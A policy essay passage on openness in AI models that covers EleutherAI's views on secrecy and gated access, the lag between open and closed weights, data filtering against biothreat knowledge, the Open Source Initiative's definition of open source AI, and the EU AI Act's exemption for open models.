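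Such arrangements could meet many of EleutherAI's scientific needs. They could improve on open release in one respect, because approved researchers could examine the leading closed models, which are stronger than anything available for download. But Biderman specifically objected to a world in which outsiders can learn about models only through "company-approved outside audits", and a company that picks its own examiners can avoid hostile ones. Having an independent body choose the examiners and guarantee them access for a fixed period would answer much of her objection. That body might well have turned away EleutherAI's own founders, though, since most of them had no standing in the field in 2020.

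### How long secrecy lasts

EleutherAI's own record is a check on its claim that secrecy is futile. In 2021 the group argued that if volunteers with donated computing power could build something like GPT-3, just about anyone could. Yet the group's GPT-NeoX-20B appeared 20 months after the GPT-3 API opened and had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3.

OpenAI described GPT-3's design in its paper but kept the training code and weights secret. By one estimate, publishing the code would have brought GPT-NeoX-20B forward by about two months (plausibly one to six) and saved Meta, which trained a model as large as GPT-3, only about two weeks. Keeping the code secret therefore did little to slow a rich company, as EleutherAI had predicted. Keeping the weights secret had a larger effect. If OpenAI had published them in June 2020, anyone could have downloaded GPT-3 immediately. Instead, people who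 could not afford to train such a model had to wait about two years to download a comparable one.

In 2024 the NTIA received several estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) thought that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag. EleutherAI considered the lag hard to predict, because open models depended on funding that a few wealthy backers could withdraw at any time.

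By late 2026 the lag was shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity, the field that led Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3.

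Open-weight models lag closed ones by months, so if a closed developer keeps a dangerous ability to itself, another company will probably publish weights with a similar ability within a year. Permanent secrecy therefore offers little lasting protection. But a few months is long enough to warn software companies, repair the worst flaws and test a model's safeguards. The lag is a reason to delay release briefly but not for long, because once attackers can download an equally capable model from someone else, holding back the weights mainly hurts researchers and customers.

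The effect of a delay also depends on which developer waits. If the company with the strongest open-weight model delays it by two months, attackers may have to wait two months longer for that level of ability, but the same delay by a company in fifth place would hardly affect them. The lag depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese ones, continuing to publish. If all of them adopted staged release, the lag would grow and each company's delay would achieve more. EleutherAI's futility argument is partly a prediction about what other developers will do, and it becomes weaker if they cooperate.

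Delays hinder researchers more when models improve quickly. Z.ai's two-week wait made little difference to a project that takes a year. After a six-month wait, however, scientists would receive a model that newer ones had already overtaken, and their warnings about it might come too late to influence its successors.

### Taking out dangerous knowledge before release

EleutherAI has also worked on making weights safer to publish, which would reduce the need for gated release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether removing text about biological threats from the training data would keep a model ignorant of the subject even after an attacker fine-tuned it. The study was by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and others.

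The researchers first searched the data for suspicious terms, then used a smaller model to judge the documents the search flagged. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, and compared those trained on filtered data with one trained on all the data.

Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times the resistance provided by existing defences that developers apply after training.

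An attacker can get around much of the protection by supplying the right documents or connecting the model to a search engine. The models were also small, and a more capable one might infer some of what was filtered out. Filtering is easiest when the dangerous material is a small and separate part of a subject. It would be much harder to filter out material on security flaws and still train a model that writes good software, so the method offers less help with a model like GLM-5.3.

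Where filtering works, it suits EleutherAI's aims well, because nobody has to approve the users. The developer still needs time before release to check that the dangerous knowledge is gone, but it can do that by running its own attacks on the model, without an API.

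## The Open Source Initiative: a definition of openness without permission

EleutherAI wants outsiders to have enough of a model to study it. The Open Source Initiative goes further and wants anyone to be able to use a system, for any purpose, without asking its owner. It has applied this principle to software since 1998. Under its Open Source Definition, a licence must let people change a program and pass it on, and must not exclude any group of people or field of work. The developer must also supply the source code in the "preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

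The source code rule did not fit AI. A programmer changes the Linux operating system by editing instructions that other programmers wrote. But nobody writes a language model's weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what to change. The "source" could be the weights, because people fine-tune them directly. It could also be the training data, which shaped the weights, or the code that ran the training. Nobody had a clear answer when the Initiative started work on the problem, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The answer affects who controls a model, because any part a developer may withhold gives it an advantage over everyone else.

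### Drafting the definition

The Open Source Initiative began consulting in 2022 and at first proposed to finish in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow. Companies were already misusing the term "open source AI", and EU regulators might write their own definition first. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024.

Workshops in the United States and Ethiopia produced the wording of the basic freedoms. In February 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one AI system and voted on which parts people need to use, study, modify and share it. Stella Biderman and two EleutherAI colleagues joined the Pythia group, and two Meta employees joined the Llama 2 group. The votes put weights and training code in the top category, but training data only under "maybe required". The Initiative admits that it set the cutoff just above that category arbitrarily. It wanted to test whether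 a rule that left out training data would accept models that were plainly not open.

Volunteers then tried the draft on 13 systems, though most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. As the Initiative had hoped, the rule admitted Pythia, whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States, and excluded Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2. But the drafters knew which results they wanted, so this is weak evidence that the rule draws the line in the right place.

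The Initiative released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, with endorsements from Mozilla and EleutherAI.

### What a developer has to supply

Open Source Initiative version 1.0 lists four freedoms. People must be able to use the system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, a developer has to supply three components:

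- Data information: a full description of the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, with a list of where to get any data that is public or for sale.
- Code: everything used to prepare the data and to train and run the system, under a licence the Initiative approves.
- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under terms the Initiative approves.

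The data information must be detailed enough for "a skilled person" to "build a substantially equivalent system". A skilled person is someone with the current knowledge and experience to do the job. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records that it cannot publish. The hospital meets this requirement if engineers at another hospital could use its description of the data to assemble records with the same structure from their own patients and train a similar model. The description "records from 40,000 patients" would not be enough, because the engineers would not know which patients to include or how to label their records.

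In an earlier draft, Open Source Initiative version 0.0.8, the test was whether the skilled person could recreate the system "using the same or similar data". Version 1.0 drops that phrase and does not explain how close a system has to be to count as "substantially equivalent". Two models could have similar test scores and make quite different mistakes. Proving equivalence for a large model would also take a full training run, which few reviewers could afford, so in practice reviewers have to judge from the documents.

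### Four kinds of release

| Release | Example | Open source AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or chat window only | ChatGPT, Claude | No | Outsiders get none of the three components |
| Downloadable weights with restrictions on use | Llama 2 | No | The licence limits reuse, and the training data is undisclosed |
| Permissively licensed weights without data information | Mixtral | No | People may use the weights freely but lack required components |
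| Weights, code and full data information | Pythia | Yes | All three components are available on open terms |

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of closed models. The other three verdicts come from the 2024 trial, and the Initiative stresses that they are not certifications. It approves licences but does not inspect individual AI systems, so a developer can call a model open source without anyone having checked the claim.

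BLOOM, another model in the trial, shows how strict the rule on permission is. BigScience, a large research collaboration, built BLOOM and documented it well, but the model's licence forbids a list of harmful uses. The Initiative thought BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed the licence. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future, objects that many freely shared models have such "responsible AI" licences and that openness with a few restrictions can still be worth having.

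### Permission and staged release

A model available only through an API cannot meet the definition, no matter how many people get accounts. Giving the weights only to approved users does not meet it either. Open source terms would let any of those users publish the model, so the developer has to forbid sharing to keep access limited, which violates the fourth freedom. A model released in stages can therefore become open source only at the last stage, when anyone may have the weights, and only if the code and data information come with them. A developer who releases smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, could make each of them open source while still holding back the largest.

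The definition allows staged release. It sets no timetable and doesn't require anyone to release anything. A company can test a model behind an API for a year and then publish all three components. The model is then as open as if the company had published them on the first day, but the company can't call it open source until it has done so.

The definition explains what people give up while they wait for permission. A company that grants permission can refuse it to a competitor. It can require a university to share results before publication in exchange for access, or close the account of a newspaper that has embarrassed it. Even if the company never does any of these things, it has power over all three, because people who depend on its permission will take care not to lose it. Mozilla, in writing about prices, and EleutherAI, in writing about research, both describe particular uses of this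 power. The Initiative objects to the power itself, even when the company that holds it has so far used it well.

The power to refuse access also lets a company cut off criminals, as OpenAI did with state-linked hackers. An open source licence rules out justified refusals along with unjustified ones. The law still applies to anyone who commits a crime with an open model, but enforcement usually comes after the harm. Nobody can recall published weights. Supporters of staged release see this as the weights' main danger, while the Initiative sees it as what makes users independent. How to weigh the danger against the independence depends on how much damage a particular model could do, but the definition treats a model that transcribes speech the same as one that breaks into computers.

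### Openness and safety in the comment to the NTIA

The Initiative was more cautious in its comment to the NTIA, which it sent in March 2024 while still drafting the definition. The Open Source Initiative (2024) urged officials to encourage open source AI "to the greatest extent possible". It credited the success of open source software to "permissionless innovation" and cited an estimate that such software is worth $8.8 trillion. It opposed restrictions on fields of use, such as licence terms that bar military or medical work, because they also prevent good uses of a tool.

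However, the Initiative acknowledged in its comment that openness "does not automatically mean ethical, right or just", and that there is an "ongoing tension" between a system being open and being safe. It did not propose a way to resolve the tension, and it did not discuss staged release or API access, although the NTIA had asked about both. Like Mozilla, it argued that independent research on open systems also improves safety.

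The software figures are good evidence that permissionless sharing can create enormous value. They do not settle whether dangerous models should be shared the same way, because they measure what businesses save by using open source software and leave out any harm. The comment also qualified its main point, that open source AI should be free of limits on its scope, with the phrase "to the greatest degree practical". Version 1.0 of the definition has no such qualification. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative explains that the definition neither requires nor prevents responsible development, and treats government regulation as "a separate conversation".

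That is a reasonable division of labour for a body that approves licences, but it means the definition cannot show that a particular safety gate is wrong. If a government required six months of testing before anyone published a powerful model's weights, the definition would establish only that the model was not open source during those months.

### The argument over training data

The rule on training data caused the most argument. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, objected that a system is not open source unless its training data is freely available to everyone. Open Future thought the rule pragmatic, but argued that if any component of an AI system resembles source code, it is the training data. It would have preferred the Initiative to reserve "open source" for systems with open data and find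 another name for the rest.

The critics have a point about control. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, its code and a good description of its data, but withholds the data. Other people can fine-tune the model, but only the developer can remove faulty records and train the same model again, while everyone else has to collect new data first. The developer also decides which data it cannot share, and nobody checks that decision.

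The Open Source Initiative replied that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Patients, for example, may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records but not to let it publish them. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also describes several copyright problems. EU law allows developers to train on some protected works but not to redistribute them. Countries disagree about what is free to copy, and Italy claims rights over Michelangelo's *David*. Any very large dataset will also contain some protected material by accident.

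A full-data rule would shift some control from developers to copyright owners. If a publisher forced EleutherAI to withdraw one book from the Pile, Pythia would stop being open source, though its users could still do everything they could before. The Initiative's rule avoids this, but the Initiative's defence of it covers only data that a developer cannot lawfully share. In its answers to common questions, the Initiative says developers must share open data, but the definition itself requires only a description of the data and a list of where to find it. Putting the stricter wording into the definition would answer much of the criticism without excluding hospitals.

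Some companies objected from the other side. Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, publicly disagreed with the definition once it came out. Open Future took this as a sign that the definition was putting pressure on companies that misuse the term. But a year later Bruce Perens, who wrote the original 1998 definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI companies had not accepted the Initiative's authority and were still calling models open source when they were not. In the same article, Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry group OpenUK, mentioned a report sponsored by Meta whose authors had made up their own definition.

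Mozilla sided with the Initiative. In the Initiative's announcement (Open Source Initiative, 2024), Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir warned that an "ideologically pristine" standard "could end up backfiring" if no developer would meet it.

### What the label is worth in European law

A company that ignores the Initiative's definition risks little more than its reputation. Releasing a model as open source can reduce a developer's obligations under the EU's AI Act, but the Act has its own test for which models qualify.

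The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Open source developers are exempt from three of these duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to businesses that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

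For a model to qualify as open source under the EU AI Act, its developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute it for free, and must publish the weights along with information about its architecture and use. The Initiative also requires the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, which the Act does not. A model like Mixtral could therefore be open source under European law but fail the Initiative's test.

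The Act also allows more gating, at least as the European Commission reads it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, the Commission would let a developer verify users' identities before a download, provided the check does not unfairly discriminate against people from particular countries. It also accepts licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate. A licence like BLOOM's might pass on that basis. But the licence must still allow redistribution, so an identity check would not keep the weights from unverified people for long. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

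Staged release delays the exemption. The Commission counts a model as on the market from its first appearance in the EU, including through an API. A developer who starts with an API has no public weights and cannot claim the exemption, so the documentation duties apply during that stage. Publishing the weights later under a suitable licence could lift those duties. This gives small developers a modest reason to skip the API stage.

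The incentive disappears for the most powerful models, where staging makes most sense. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Their developers have to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models with fines. According to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, a separate exemption for open source AI systems has little practical effect because most of the Act's duties fall on kinds of system that the exemption does not cover.

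### Still version 1.0

The Initiative planned to review the definition every quarter but has not revised it. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a notice for a conference session, advertised news of recommendations to the board on steps towards an updated version. A year later the Initiative was still gathering opinions at invited discussions in Raleigh and Barcelona, announced in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). The Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), a conference report from 1 December, still links to version 1.0.

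No government appears to have written the definition into law. The French government's digital directorate endorsed it at the launch as a user of AI, but this endorsement does not commit France to anything. In its 2025 report, the Open Source Initiative welcomed government funding of open source AI but named no government that had adopted the definition.

The Initiative has also campaigned for models that do not meet its own definition. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), it joined a university-led group in calling for more open American models, on the grounds that they promote competition through local control and lower costs. Although Stefano Maffulli insisted in 2025 that a system either is open source or is not, the Initiative now argues that open weights are a clear improvement on closed models. By that reasoning, a developer who offers a model only through an API for two months and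 then publishes its weights has done something worthwhile, but must also release the code and data information before calling the model open source.
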